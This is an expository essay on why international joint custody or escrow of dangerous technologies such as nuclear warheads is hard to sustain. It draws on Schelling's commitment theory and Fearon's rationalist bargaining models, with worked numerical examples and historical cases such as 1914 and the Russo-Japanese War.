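# Schelling and Fearon on why international custody of dangerous technologies is hard to sustain

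## What joint custody is, and why failure to agree is a puzzle

Joint custody is an arrangement under which no state can use or move a dangerous asset without the consent of others. In a similar arrangement, escrow, the owner places an asset with a third party or under observation, and it is released only on conditions agreed beforehand. Planners proposed international ownership of atomic energy in 1946, others later proposed escrow for nuclear warheads, and some now propose shared keys for the chips that run artificial intelligence. States have seldom adopted or kept such schemes. Much of the theory that explains why comes from Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied how parties to a conflict bind themselves, and James Fearon, an American political scientist who asked why states fight when a deal would leave both better off.

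### Three forms of custody

The word escrow comes from property law. FindLaw's *Escrow* defines it as a deed, money or other property that a third party holds and turns over only when a condition is met. A house buyer's deposit is a common example. The buyer and seller don't need to trust each other, because the holder has no stake in the sale and a court can enforce the contract.

States can likewise have a third party hold an asset. In January 1981, President Jimmy Carter signed orders that put Iranian assets into escrow at the Bank of England. According to the text of the order published by OFAC, the US Treasury's sanctions office, the account was in the name of Algeria's central bank, and Iran would receive the assets once Algeria certified that 52 American hostages had left Iran.

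Rivals can also leave the assets where they are and watch each other's stores. Stansfield Turner, a former director of the CIA, wanted the United States to take the warheads off 1,000 missiles, store them nearby with Russian observers watching, and invite Russia to do the same, according to Salon's *A Pretty Scary Situation* (1997).

Joint custody can also mean that several keys are needed to use the asset. British crews manned the 60 Thor nuclear missiles that the United States sent to Britain from 1958, while Americans maintained the warheads, according to Kirtland Air Force Base. Time magazine described a picture of an American major wearing the keys to a lock on the control board around his neck.

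These arrangements protect against different things. A holder such as Algeria's central bank must be able to refuse the owner, which is easy with money on a bank's books and harder with a bomb. Observers at a warhead store can warn of a breakout, meaning a move from compliance to possession of the forbidden capability, but they do not block it. The value of their warning depends on the response window, the time other states have to act before the breakout becomes decisive. A second key prevents a launch unless someone who holds the missile finds a way to bypass it.

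A promise to consult is weaker than any of them. Britain had one from the United States before the Thor missiles arrived, but it came with no lock on any aircraft. A communiqué of January 1952 made the emergency use of American bases in Britain a matter for "joint decision", but added "in the light of the circumstances prevailing at the time", which the National Security Archive describes as an escape clause.

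### What is missing between states

If a house buyer breaks the contract, the seller can go to court, and the court can seize the buyer's property. International courts have no officers to enforce their rulings. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can make them keep their promises, not that there is disorder.

The lack of an enforcer does not fully explain why custody fails. Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, gave the classic version of the enforcement explanation in 1959, when he wrote that "war occurs because there is nothing to prevent it." Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, accepts that anarchy matters but finds this explanation incomplete. Anarchy leaves states free to use force, but it does not explain why they would want to when fighting harms even the winner and they are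 equally free to negotiate. Anarchy is also constant, while most states are at peace most of the time, so it cannot by itself explain why one dispute ends in war and another in a treaty. Fearon concedes that much the same objection holds against his own explanations until someone specifies the circumstances in which they apply.

Fearon uses a pair of gunslingers to show when anarchy does prevent a peaceful agreement. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, at no risk, but each prefers that both live in peace to a gunfight that either might lose. An effective sheriff could keep the peace. Without one, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. The problem arises because there is no sheriff and because a shot in the back would leave nobody to retaliate. Two neighbours without that temptation could live in peace without a sheriff. For any custody scheme, then, one has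 to ask what a state would gain by breaking it, as well as who would punish the breach.

### Fighting as a costly lottery

Fearon's basic model makes the puzzle exact. Two states, A and B, dispute something that they can divide, and x is the share that goes to A, anywhere from 0 to 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p and takes everything, and B wins with probability 1 − p. Fighting costs A the amount cA and costs B the amount cB, both greater than zero and both measured against the value of the prize. (A state that cares little about the prize therefore has a high cost in this sense, even if it expects little damage.)

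War is then a costly lottery. If the states are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about average winnings, fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. State A prefers peace when its share x is above p − cA. State B gets 1 − x from peace, so it prefers peace when x is below p + cB. The splits between p − cA and p + cB form the bargaining range, the set of settlements that every party prefers to fighting. Its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war, so the range exists as long as war costs anything.

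In Fearon's illustration, two players must agree on how to divide $100. If they don't, each pays $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Each player would win $50 on average, or $30 after the cost of fighting, so neither should accept less than $30. Any whole-dollar split that gives each player at least $31 leaves both better off than fighting. The range of possible deals is $40 wide, which equals the combined cost of fighting.

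A peaceful settlement can be better than war for both sides even when one is stronger. Slantchev (2005), in a set of lecture notes called *Causes of War*, gives the example of a territory worth $10 billion, which A would win with a probability of 65%, at a cost of $2 billion to A and $1 billion to B. War has an expected value of $4.5 billion for A and $2.5 billion for B. Both expect to profit from it, and political scientists had often treated that as a sufficient explanation for war. Yet the two sides' minimum demands add up to only $7 billion, so a settlement leaves $3 billion to share. If they split this surplus evenly, A gets $6 billion and B gets $4 billion. A can get the larger share without fighting because both sides know it would probably win a war.

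Custody arrangements are supposed to last, so the model has to value future payoffs. Models usually do this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff is multiplied for each period of delay. If δ is 0.9, $100 next year is worth $90 today, and $100 every year forever, starting now, is worth 100/(1 − δ), or $1,000. Fearon's multi-period model assumes that the winner of a war keeps the prize for good, which makes war worth p/(1 − δ) − cA to A. Both sides still do better under some fixed division, repeated every period, than they would by going to war.

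The range of acceptable splits is narrower, though. Suppose the $100 in the example arrives every year, a stream worth $1,000 today, and each side still has even odds of winning but pays $20 only once to fight. War is then worth $500 minus $20, or $480, which is equivalent to $48 a year, so acceptable splits run only from $48 to $52. When a war settles matters permanently, its cost is spread over a long future and weighs less on patient states. Acceptable deals still exist, but they leave less room for error or greed.

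### What the result assumes

The result rests on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers very demanding. The first is that there is some true probability that A would win, and that the states know there is one. They may disagree about what it is, and if both are optimistic, the bargaining range can be hard for them to see. But they cannot both be right, and rational leaders should realise that terms acceptable to both exist.

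The states must also be risk-neutral or risk-averse. Roughly, a leader must like half of the prize for certain at least as much as a coin toss for all or nothing. Risk aversion widens the bargaining range. A leader who loves risk enough could prefer the toss to any fair division. Fearon compares such a leader to a compulsive gambler and gives Hitler as a possible example.

Finally, the states must be able to divide the thing in dispute finely enough for some division to fall inside the range. This assumption looks shakiest for dangerous technology, since a warhead is either in the store or out of it. Slantchev illustrates the difficulty by supposing that the $10 billion territory consists of an oil well worth $8 billion and a river worth $2 billion. Whoever gets only the river gets less than they would expect from war, so no division of the land satisfies both sides. Shared control solves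 the problem. If A works the well and pays B a tenth of the profits, and B also takes the river, A ends up with $7.2 billion and B with $2.8 billion, which is more than either would expect from war. A payment of $1 billion from A to B, on top of the river, would also work.

Fearon argues that states can usually find a middle way through purchases, linked issues or lotteries. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have apparently drawn lots for construction contracts to avoid wars among themselves. Where states cannot find a middle way, he suspects the cause is domestic politics more than the nature of the issue. Two princes could in principle have taken turns on the Spanish throne in 1870, but nobody proposed it.

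Joint custody can itself be seen as one of these devices, since it lets states share something they cannot divide. Indivisibility is therefore a weak explanation for why joint custody is rare. The oil example hints at a better one. If A controls the well and is supposed to pay B later, B has no court to turn to if the payments stop.

Fearon makes a larger simplification beyond the three assumptions, which is to treat each state as a single rational actor. He sets aside leaders who misjudge the costs of war and leaders who benefit from war while soldiers and citizens bear its costs, though he says that both matter in practice. The model therefore cannot show that all failures to agree have rational causes. But it does establish that opposed interests alone don't explain a failure to agree, because the model already assumes opposed interests and a deal is still available.

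### Arms races waste resources too

Custody schemes mostly target the competition to build or hold a dangerous capability, which is more common than war. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that arming is puzzling for the same reason war is. Weapons improve a state's prospects in a war and so strengthen its bargaining position in disputes, but states could negotiate the same outcome and save the cost of the weapons. They find arming more puzzling than war because wars are rare and arming goes on everywhere.

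Suppose the two players in Fearon's example share $100 every year and each spends $20 a year on arms that cancel out. Each gets $50 and keeps $30. Both do better under any agreement to stop arming that gives each side more than $30 a year, so either side's share can be anywhere between $30 and $70. Here the range is the same however patient the players are, because the waste recurs every year.

The sums at stake are large. World military spending reached $2,887 billion in 2025, up 2.9% from 2024 after inflation, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI 2026). A single deal could save only part of that, since states also arm against third parties and for purposes unrelated to a rival. Still, agreements are few. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, fewer than one a year and only somewhat more than the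 number of wars between states. Even this count includes terms that victors imposed on the defeated, such as the Treaty of Versailles.

The analogy between arming and war is limited, because a state that gives up its weapons may invite attack, while one that gives up fighting loses nothing it needs for its safety. In *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, Fearon (2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. They can agree to limit their military competition, but only as far as what he calls a "war constraint" allows. Arms bought for deterrence also cost money, which makes the status quo less attractive to the state that pays for them and so affects how safe its neighbour can feel. Some of the $40 in the example may therefore be the cost of having no higher authority to protect states from each other, and a realistic custody deal would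 aim to recover the rest.

### Where a custody deal can fail

If acceptable terms usually exist, something must stop states from agreeing on them or from making the agreement work. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, observes that in nearly every attempt at cooperation, states first bargain over which agreement to have, then monitor and enforce it. Together with the puzzle about war, this gives three possible sources of the problem.

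The parties may fail to find terms that both prefer. The range of such terms depends on p, cA and cB, and each state has private information about its own strength, stocks and resolve. A state that expects to bargain has reason to misrepresent this information. For example, a government that admitted how much it feared a race would invite a worse offer.

They may find more than one set of such terms but fail to agree on which to adopt. Both players would do better with a split of $31 and $69 than by fighting, and the same is true of a split of $69 and $31, but each player's share differs by $38 between the two. In a custody deal, the sides would disagree in the same way about whose territory holds the store, who appoints the guards and how many states must consent to a release. Each side can hold out, hoping the other gives way first, while both keep paying for the race.

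The parties may also agree and then fail to keep the terms. Without a court to enforce it, the agreement has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party keeps it because breaking it would leave that party worse off. When all parties prefer a deal today but one would later gain by breaking it, they face a commitment problem, and if they foresee this they may never sign. Fearon argues that states have no reason to bargain seriously over an agreement they expect to collapse, so serious talks tend to take place where enforcement already looks feasible. People who study failed negotiations will therefore find mostly disputes over terms, even if the fear of cheating has kept far more deals from ever being negotiated.

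## Schelling: agreements hold when the parties can bind themselves

Thomas Schelling thought that agreeing on terms and keeping to them both depend on a party's ability to bind itself. A party that can visibly give up some of its freedom of choice can get better terms and make promises that the other side has reason to believe. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) worked this out for buyers, sellers, unions and governments, and *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) applied it to nuclear rivals. On this view, a state that wants a custody deal should look for something that would leave it worse off if it cheated.

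### Why the bargaining range does not settle the terms

Schelling's main example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000. Suppose the seller would take anything above $15,000 and each knows the other's limit. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. If the buyer offers $16,000, the seller can truthfully say that the buyer would rather pay $18,000 than lose the house. The buyer can reply, also truthfully, that the seller would rather take $16,000 than lose the sale. At every price in the range, at least one of them would have conceded more if he had to, and the other knows it. Each should concede only if he expects the other not to, and they can't tell from anything about the house which of them will concede.

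If the buyer simply announced that he would never pay more than $16,000, the seller would have no reason to believe him, because the buyer would still come out $3,000 ahead at $17,000. In Schelling's example, the buyer instead signs an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $17,000, the house would now cost him $22,000, which is $2,000 more than it is worth to him. He would walk away from any price above $16,000, and the seller knows this. The seller can only accept $16,000 or keep the house, so he accepts. The buyer gains $4,000 because he deliberately made himself worse off at every higher price.

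The seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, since the third party collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Or the seller can commit first, to $19,000. If both commit before they hear from each other, there is no sale, even though both would have accepted any price within a range.

Governments have no notary to certify such bets, and Schelling found it remarkable that neither people nor nations have a simple, universal way to commit themselves. Governments can, however, use their legislatures and public opinion. Negotiators often make public statements before a conference so that voters at home will not forgive a concession. A government could tell its voters that no foreign guard will ever stand on its soil, while its rival tells its own voters that it will never trust a store without foreign guards. Each would be trying to get better terms, but the two commitments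 together would make a deal impossible. Fearon's two players with $100 to divide would likewise end up fighting if both had sworn to take at least $69.

### Threats and promises

A threat, in Schelling's sense, is a commitment to do something that the threatener would rather not do when the time comes, such as answering a small border incursion with an all-out nuclear attack. He has to carry it out only if it fails, and by then doing so would hurt both sides and achieve nothing, so both would rather he didn't. The other side can foresee this, so to be believed, the threatener needs to have left himself no choice but to carry out the threat.

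A promise is a commitment to the other party, who can hold the promiser to it or release him. Unlike a threat, which burdens its maker when it fails, a promise burdens its maker when it succeeds, because the other side has then done its part and he still has to do his. An agreement needs promises whenever it leaves someone an incentive to cheat, and a promise is useful only if it binds its maker when he would gain by breaking it.

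Binding yourself to an agreement can be very hard, even when both sides want it. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to let his victim go. The victim would promise not to talk, but both know that once he is free, nothing stops him from going to the police. If the victim has ever done something that would expose him to blackmail, he can confess it to the kidnapper. If he hasn't, he might do something of the kind in front of him. His promise is then believable because the kidnapper could ruin him for breaking it. Companies benefit in the same way from the right to be sued, since a firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money.

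Schelling applies this to weapons in a passage that is probably his best argument for custody. A country known to be close to an overwhelming surprise-attack weapon may have reason to renounce it unilaterally, because a desperate enemy might otherwise strike while it still can. So even the leader in a race, which seems to have the most to lose from joint control, would gain from giving up the weapon if that kept its rival from attacking. Schelling adds that the leader would need a way to give it up that the rival could believe. Joint custody, if it worked, would provide one.

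Threats and promises often work only in combination. A government that wants spies to come forward must promise them immunity as well as threaten to hunt them relentlessly, because otherwise a spy who confesses is no better off than one who gets caught. A custody treaty that punished states for hidden warheads would face the same problem on its first day, so it would need an amnesty for any state that declared them.

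### Binding a state to a custody deal

Schelling writes that enforcement requires at least someone who can punish a breach and a way to detect one. Between states, the punishment is often just that the other side leaves the agreement too. States can do little about the lack of an outside authority to punish breaches, but they can choose terms that make a breach easy to see, even if those terms cover something other than what they care about. Someone who buys a vote in a secret ballot can't check how the voter voted, so he may pay only if his candidate wins. Similarly, two countries that want to keep an island out of military use may have to make the island useless.

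A custody deal could oblige each state to keep a counted number of warheads in a named building, or to dismantle the plants that make them. An obligation to "renounce" the weapon would leave nothing to count. But a count covers only the warheads a state has declared, so even an accurate one would not reveal a warhead that was never brought to the building.

Visible terms also make penalties more believable. If a man wants to kick a dog, Schelling suggests threatening him with a modest punishment for each step he takes towards it. In a custody deal, the early steps might be turning back an inspector or moving a crate without notice. A government might well impose a small sanction for either, but few would believe its threat to go to war over the final seizure. Small penalties stop being useful if a state can go from the first step to the last before others can respond.

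Hostages are an older device. A king who sent his daughter to live at an enemy's court gave the enemy a way to punish him. Schelling proposes a modern version, not altogether seriously, in which every American five-year-old attends kindergarten in Russia, with each new class arriving before the old one leaves. He sees no chance that the United States would then start a nuclear war against Russia, but he is less sure that the Russians would be convinced. A king may secretly dislike his daughter, and outsiders cannot see what a government values. The side that takes the hostages must also make a believable promise to give them back.

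In a custody deal, states could deposit money abroad or build their sensitive plants on each other's territory. The deposit would deter a breach only if it were worth more to its owner than what the owner could gain by cheating. If the weapon could decide a war, it is hard to think of a large enough deposit other than the population itself. Schelling thought that the nuclear powers had already exchanged their populations as hostages. Two countries that cannot shield their cities from each other's missiles hold each other's people hostage without moving anyone, as long as neither can destroy the other's ability to strike back.

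States can also bind themselves by handing a decision to someone else or by sharing control of it. The house buyer could send an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and will not meet again for several months. A firm can require several signatures on a cheque, which is joint custody on a small scale. Criminals who don't trust each other can tear a treasure map in half, or have one carry the gun and the other the ammunition. States could store warheads in one country and the missiles for them in another, or employ an international staff under release rules that no single government can change.

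One weakness of agents is that a state could bribe or threaten the holder, just as the house seller could pay off the man who took the bet. Schelling's remedy is to make the third party hard to reach, for example by betting with many people instead of one. A custody scheme could spread the keys among many states for the same reason, but any one of them could then block a release that the others thought urgent. The torn map has a different weakness, because half a map is useless to an owner who cannot draw the other half, whereas a state that built the first warheads can usually build more.

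The last device is to divide a large exchange into small steps. Schelling imagines two people who each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second is tempted to keep the money, so neither wants to pay first. If they take turns paying in a hundred instalments of $10,000, neither has ever paid more than $10,000 beyond what the other has, and each has a reason to continue because the other will stop if he does. Schelling also recommends minor agreements as practice before a major one, so that each side can show it understands the value of a record of good faith.

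Small steps work well when the last instalment is worth about as much as the first, but with weapons the last is often worth more. Suppose that two rivals each have 1,000 warheads and bring them to a joint store in batches of 100. If one delivers its last batch and the other doesn't, the cheat has 100 warheads at hand and its rival has none. Batches of ten would not help much, because ten warheads against none could still be decisive, and that advantage might be worth more than all the trust the two could build afterwards. Fearon likewise says that no prospect of later dealings can restrain his gunslingers.

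### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state may also break an agreement it would like to keep because it thinks the other side is about to break it. Schelling introduces this problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder thinks the burglar is about to shoot, and so on, and each further guess seems to add a reason to fire first. Schelling points out that two business partners who suspect each other of planning to run off with their joint assets face the same problem, so it bears directly on custody.

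He gives the problem these payoffs:

| | B waits | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | A gets 1, B gets 1 | A gets −0.5, B gets 0.5 |
| **A attacks** | A gets 0.5, B gets −0.5 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Both sides prefer peace to even a successful surprise attack. But if B is going to attack, A does better by attacking too, because it gets 0 instead of −0.5. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from a case in which one side would want to attack whatever the other did. Fearon later worked out how large a first-strike advantage (the gain in the chance of winning from acting first instead of second) has to be to produce that second case.

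Schelling assumes, as a starting point for the fear, a known probability P that the other side will attack without good reason, through irrationality, error or accident. Let h be the gain from a successful surprise attack, so the victim gets −h. The expected value of waiting is (1 − P) − Ph, and that of attacking is (1 − P)h, because a clash in which both attack is worth 0. Waiting is therefore better when P is less than 1 − h. In the table h is 0.5, so P has to be below 0.5. If P is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.7 and attacking is worth 0.4. If P is 0.6, waiting is worth 0.1 and attacking is worth 0.2.

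Schelling wanted to know whether rational players could reason their way into a war by worrying about each other's fears, and in this model they can't. If P, the chance that a side attacks without reason, is below the limit for both sides, each can see that the other has no reason to attack out of fear, so neither needs to guess any further. If P is too high for one side, the other attacks to protect itself, and the first, foreseeing this, attacks too. Fear therefore either adds nothing to the original risk or makes war certain.

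In this model, safeguards can help by making surprise less likely. Suppose that a surprise attack succeeds only with probability Q, and otherwise leads to an even fight worth 0. The limit on P then rises from 1 − h to 1 − Qh. If h is 0.9 and P is 0.2, two sides that are sure of achieving surprise will both attack, because the limit is only 0.1. If safeguards halve the chance of surprise, the limit becomes 0.55 and both can wait. Each side therefore gains from visibly reducing its own ability to surprise the other. Schelling compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on the partnership's vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him so that they can do business. By the same reasoning, a technologically advanced state could gain from paying for safeguards that restrain it.

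Robert Powell, an American political scientist, questioned the spiral more generally. His *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (1989) identifies four general conditions that ensure a game is completely stable even though there is an advantage to striking first. He concluded that a first-strike advantage is only one of several factors that interact to make a crisis dangerous, and that strategists had paid too much attention to it. Fearon cites Powell against Schelling, as having argued that rational adversaries do not fall into the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Where each side wants to attack only if the other does, Fearon thinks they could easily solve the problem by talking, and he finds it far-fetched that two states would fail to do so if coordination were their only difficulty.

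Adding states makes the condition for stability harder to meet. In *Stability and the lack of control*, Powell asks how sure a state would have to be that war was coming before it would strike first. With M nuclear powers, a crisis is completely stable if that threshold is above (M − 1)/M, which is one half for two powers, two thirds for three and four fifths for five. The fraction is plausible because the powers' chances of striking first cannot add up to more than 1. If each of two powers would strike only when it was more than 50% sure that the other would go first, they could not both be right. With three powers, each has two others to fear, so all three can be right to see up to a two-thirds chance that another will strike first.

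Powell's objection weakens the intuitive picture of the two armed men more than it weakens Schelling's model, which had already found no gradual spiral between players who calculate. Schelling says that if the two men could talk and check each other's understanding, they could reach an informal agreement that neither would want to break. But he also describes two ways the spiral could return. One is nervousness. If a frightened man is more likely to shoot, and seeing his fear frightens the other man, the danger grows each time they look at each other, without either man deciding anything.

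False alarms can also lead perfectly rational states to attack by mistake. A radar crew can mistake an incoming bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber, and a rule that makes one mistake rarer makes the other more common. A state that has become more afraid of attack will tell its crew to react to weaker evidence, which makes a mistaken attack more likely. Its rival is then in more danger and will tend to do the same. Both would be safer if they waited for stronger evidence, but neither can see the other's instructions. If one broke an agreement to wait, the other might find out only when the missiles arrived.

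A custody scheme would produce false alarms, such as when a camera fails or a truck leaves the store at the wrong hour. Other states can ask questions first if they have months to respond, but if they have only hours, they would have to adopt rules that call for acting before they know the cause. The scheme could then provoke the breakout it was meant to prevent.

Schelling distinguishes between inspection that catches a guilty state and inspection that lets an innocent one prove its innocence. A state that is planning an attack will hide the facts, but in a false alarm both sides badly want to reveal them and may have no convincing way to do it in time. He recommends giving the inspectors of a nuclear test ban more mobility and better communications than the ban itself requires, so that they can vouch for both sides in a crisis. Observers at a warhead store could do the same if they could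 reach their own governments within minutes.

### How low limits can reward cheating

Schelling's chapter on disarmament starts from the idea that a balance between two nuclear powers is stable only when neither can use a first strike to destroy the other's ability to strike back. He therefore wanted agreements to protect the weapons each side would retaliate with, and he warned that cutting weapons indiscriminately could make a first strike more tempting.

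He illustrates this with a limit on missiles. Suppose that a country needs to have 100 missiles left after an attack in order to deter one, and that each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying its target. If the country has 200 missiles, the attacker can aim one at each and expect 100 to survive. If it has 400, one round leaves 200, so the attacker needs two missiles for each target. With 800 it needs three. To get the survivors below 100, it needs slightly more than the numbers in this table:

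| Limit for each side | Attacking missiles per target | Attacking missiles needed | Number above the attacker's own limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0 |
| 400 | 2 | 800 | 400 |
| 800 | 3 | 2,400 | 1,600 |

At the lowest limit, a state would hardly need to cheat, because the missiles it may legally own are almost enough for a disarming strike. At the highest limit, it would have to build and hide 1,600 extra missiles, twice as many as the treaty allows. Inspectors could easily miss a few missiles but would be much less likely to miss 1,600.

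Schelling calls this a greatly simplified view, too specialised to be a strong argument for arms races. It assumes that the attacker fires everything at once, or at least cannot see which targets it has already hit, and that one missile can destroy only one target. If each missile carried several warheads, an attacker would need fewer missiles and large forces would offer less protection.

The result also depends on how many missiles must survive to deter an attack and on how easy the missiles are to hit. If ten survivors were enough, limits of 80 would be as safe as the table's limits of 800, in that an attacker would again need three missiles for every target. Better protection can also make up for having fewer missiles. If each attacking missile had only a 10% chance of success, an attacker would need about 1,300 missiles to cut a force of 200 down to 100. This is why Schelling welcomed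 missile submarines on both sides, and said that the United States should search hard for ways to detect them while hoping that no such ways existed.

Full joint custody would leave states with no permitted weapons of their own, so a state that had hidden a few would face no retaliation. Schelling thought that disarmament might have to be completely successful to avoid disaster, and he returned to the problems of a disarmed world and an international force in essays of 1962 and 1963. Putting the weapons in a common store would not remove the danger, because the store would be a single target however many warheads it held. States could reduce the reward for cheating by keeping some well-protected missiles outside the arrangement, but each would then still have weapons it could use alone.

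## Fearon on hidden information: why a good deal may not be found

In Schelling's house sale, buyer and seller know each other's limits and still struggle to settle on a price. States usually have to guess the other side's limit. Fearon agrees that wrong guesses can lead to war but thinks this explanation is incomplete. If two states would both gain from a deal and lacked only the facts to find it, they could tell each other the facts. He argues that they fail to do this because each can gain by misrepresenting what it knows.

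### Why ignorance is not enough

The historian Geoffrey Blainey wrote that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." If both players in the $100 example are certain they would win, each expects to have $80 left after paying $20 to fight. Neither will accept less, so no split of the $100 can satisfy both.

Fearon asks how rational leaders could be so sure of opposite outcomes. Patriotic leaders might overrate their own soldiers, or war might be so complicated that analysts with the same facts reach different conclusions. He finds both explanations plausible, but he doesn't count either as disagreement between fully rational leaders, because he follows the game theorist John Harsanyi in assuming that rational people with the same information reach the same estimate. Rational leaders can therefore disagree only if they have private information. Even then, each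 side knows the other has secrets too, so it should distrust its own estimate. If they pooled what they knew, they would agree on the odds and could see which deals were better than war.

A state can also misjudge how willing the other is to fight. Some historians say Germany made this mistake about Russia and Britain in 1914, and Fearon asks why German leaders didn't simply ask them. Russia volunteered an answer on 21 July, when its foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. But three days earlier the German secretary of state, Jagow, had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." Russia would have given the same warning if it had been bluffing, so the warning had little effect.

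The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, also hid how firmly he backed Austria, because openly backing it would have made Germany look like the aggressor and lose support at home and in Britain. He therefore avoided asking the British directly what they would do. Fearon thinks that, as a result, the British foreign secretary, Lord Grey, may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when it had become harder for Austria and Germany to back down.

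### How a rational demand can lead to war

Fearon uses a simple model to show that private information can cause a war even when both sides agree on who would probably win. State A demands a share x of the prize, and state B either accepts or fights. As before, A would win with probability p, and the costs of fighting are cA and cB. Both states know p, but only B knows cB.

B gets 1 − x if it accepts and expects 1 − p − cB if it fights, so it fights when cB is less than x − p. A can avoid any risk by demanding exactly p, which B would accept even if cB were zero. If A demands more, it gets more when B accepts, but B is more likely to fight.

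Suppose that p is 0.5, cA is 0.1, and A believes that cB is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.4. Let d be the amount that A demands above the safe 0.5. B then fights with probability d/0.4. War is worth p − cA = 0.4 to A, and peace is worth 0.5 + d, so A's expected payoff is

0.4 × (d/0.4) + (0.5 + d) × (1 − d/0.4) = 0.5 + 0.75d − 2.5d².

This rises with d until d reaches 0.15, where the slope, 0.75 − 5d, is zero. A's best demand is therefore 0.65, and the chance of war is 0.15/0.4, or 37.5%.

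| A's demand | Chance of war | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0% | 0.500 |
| 0.55 | 12.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.65 | 37.5% | 0.556 |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 0.531 |
| 0.90 | 100% | 0.400 |

A accepts a risk of war of more than one in three to gain only about 0.056, or $5.60 if the prize is $100. B's expected payoff falls from 0.5 to about 0.378, so B loses more than twice what A gains. The difference between B's loss and A's gain is the expected cost of war.

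All of these wars are avoidable. A prefers any share above 0.4 to fighting, and B would always accept a demand of 0.5. A doesn't make that demand because it would be offering the same terms to every possible B, including one that would give up 0.9 to avoid a war. A demands less when its own cost of war is higher. With cA at 0.3, its best demand is 0.55 and the risk of war falls to 12.5%. At 0.4 or above, A makes the safe demand of 0.5. Fearon proves that, for a broad range of beliefs about cB, some risk remains whenever A's own cost is low enough.

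The model lets A make a single final demand, which is unrealistic when no court can hold A to its word. But Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay (2013), in *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining*, find that A has no reason to raise its demand after B accepts, even if it is free to. B's acceptance does show A that B's cost is fairly high, which might tempt A to ask for more, and Schelling worried that a state that yields once may be unable to persuade anyone that it won't yield again. In the example, though, a B that accepts 0.65 must have a cost of at least 0.15. A B with a lower cost would have fought over 0.65 or anything higher, so that possibility never affected A's choice between 0.65 and a higher demand. Ruling it out therefore leaves 0.65 as A's best demand.

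The results change if A can make a new offer after a refusal instead of going to war, although Fey and colleagues find that this effect shrinks as the players become more patient. Fey and Ramsay (2011) point out that scholars have also modelled crises as alternating offers or wars of attrition. The figure of 37.5% depends on this set-up and these numbers, but the trade-off between better terms and a higher risk of war can also arise with others.

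### Why cheap announcements change nothing

In the basic model, B cannot say anything before A makes its demand. Fearon therefore adds an earlier stage in which B can make any statement about its interests or its willingness to fight. The statement does not bind B or directly affect its payoff. Fearon proves that in every equilibrium in which A does not choose randomly between demands, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the overall risk of war is the same as without the statement.

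Suppose B says its cost is only 0.05. If A believed this, it would lower its demand from 0.65 to 0.55. But a B with a cost of 0.4 would then say the same thing, because it would keep 0.45 instead of 0.35. Every B would have a reason to make whatever statement produced the smallest demand, so A could learn nothing useful from it. A therefore still demands 0.65, and a B whose cost really is 0.05 still has to fight. Fearon suspects that the result also holds when A randomises, but he could not prove it.

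To be believed, B has to do something that a less determined state would not want to do. Fearon mentions building weapons, mobilising troops, signing alliances, supporting troops abroad and making public commitments that would be politically damaging to abandon. These actions are harder on a bluffer. If B mobilises and A still refuses to give way, a bluffer must either back down in public or fight a war it doesn't want, while a determined B has less to fear. Many actions are convincing because they create a real danger of war, so a state may raise that danger to show that it isn't bluffing. Mark Fey shows that rational learning can also make war more likely, because what a state learns about its chances also changes what it demands.

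### What Japan could not show in 1904

In the model, A is unsure what a war would cost B. States can also hide how strong they are, and Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War. When the Japanese imperial council decided on war on 4 February 1904, the chief of staff put the odds of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, and most European observers agreed with them. The two governments had exchanged proposals on Korea and Manchuria during 1903, but the tsar made no real compromise, largely because he and his advisers did not think Japan would dare to attack. The Russians weren't eager for a war in Asia, which they saw as a costly diversion of resources. Most historians think Japan would have compromised if Russia had.

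Japan knew things that Russia didn't. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian strengths and weaknesses in the region. Its leaders also knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their army, which outsiders had seldom seen fight. Among the European powers, only Britain, a recent ally of Japan, had a good idea of this improvement.

If Japan had merely told the Russians that its army was better than they thought, they would have had no reason to believe it. Japan might have convinced them by explaining how it planned to win, but the Russians could then have prepared for the attack. Japan's estimate of even odds depended on attacking at once, so revealing the plan would have reduced its chances of winning.

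Fearon wrote in 1995 that nobody had worked out the theory behind this trade-off. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) works it out, starting from the fact that soldiers often have easy ways to prove their strength. In 1862 a Confederate army surrounded Union troops at Munfordville, Kentucky. The Union commander, John Wilder, had refused several demands to surrender and said he would not give in without seeing for himself that he was outnumbered. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered.

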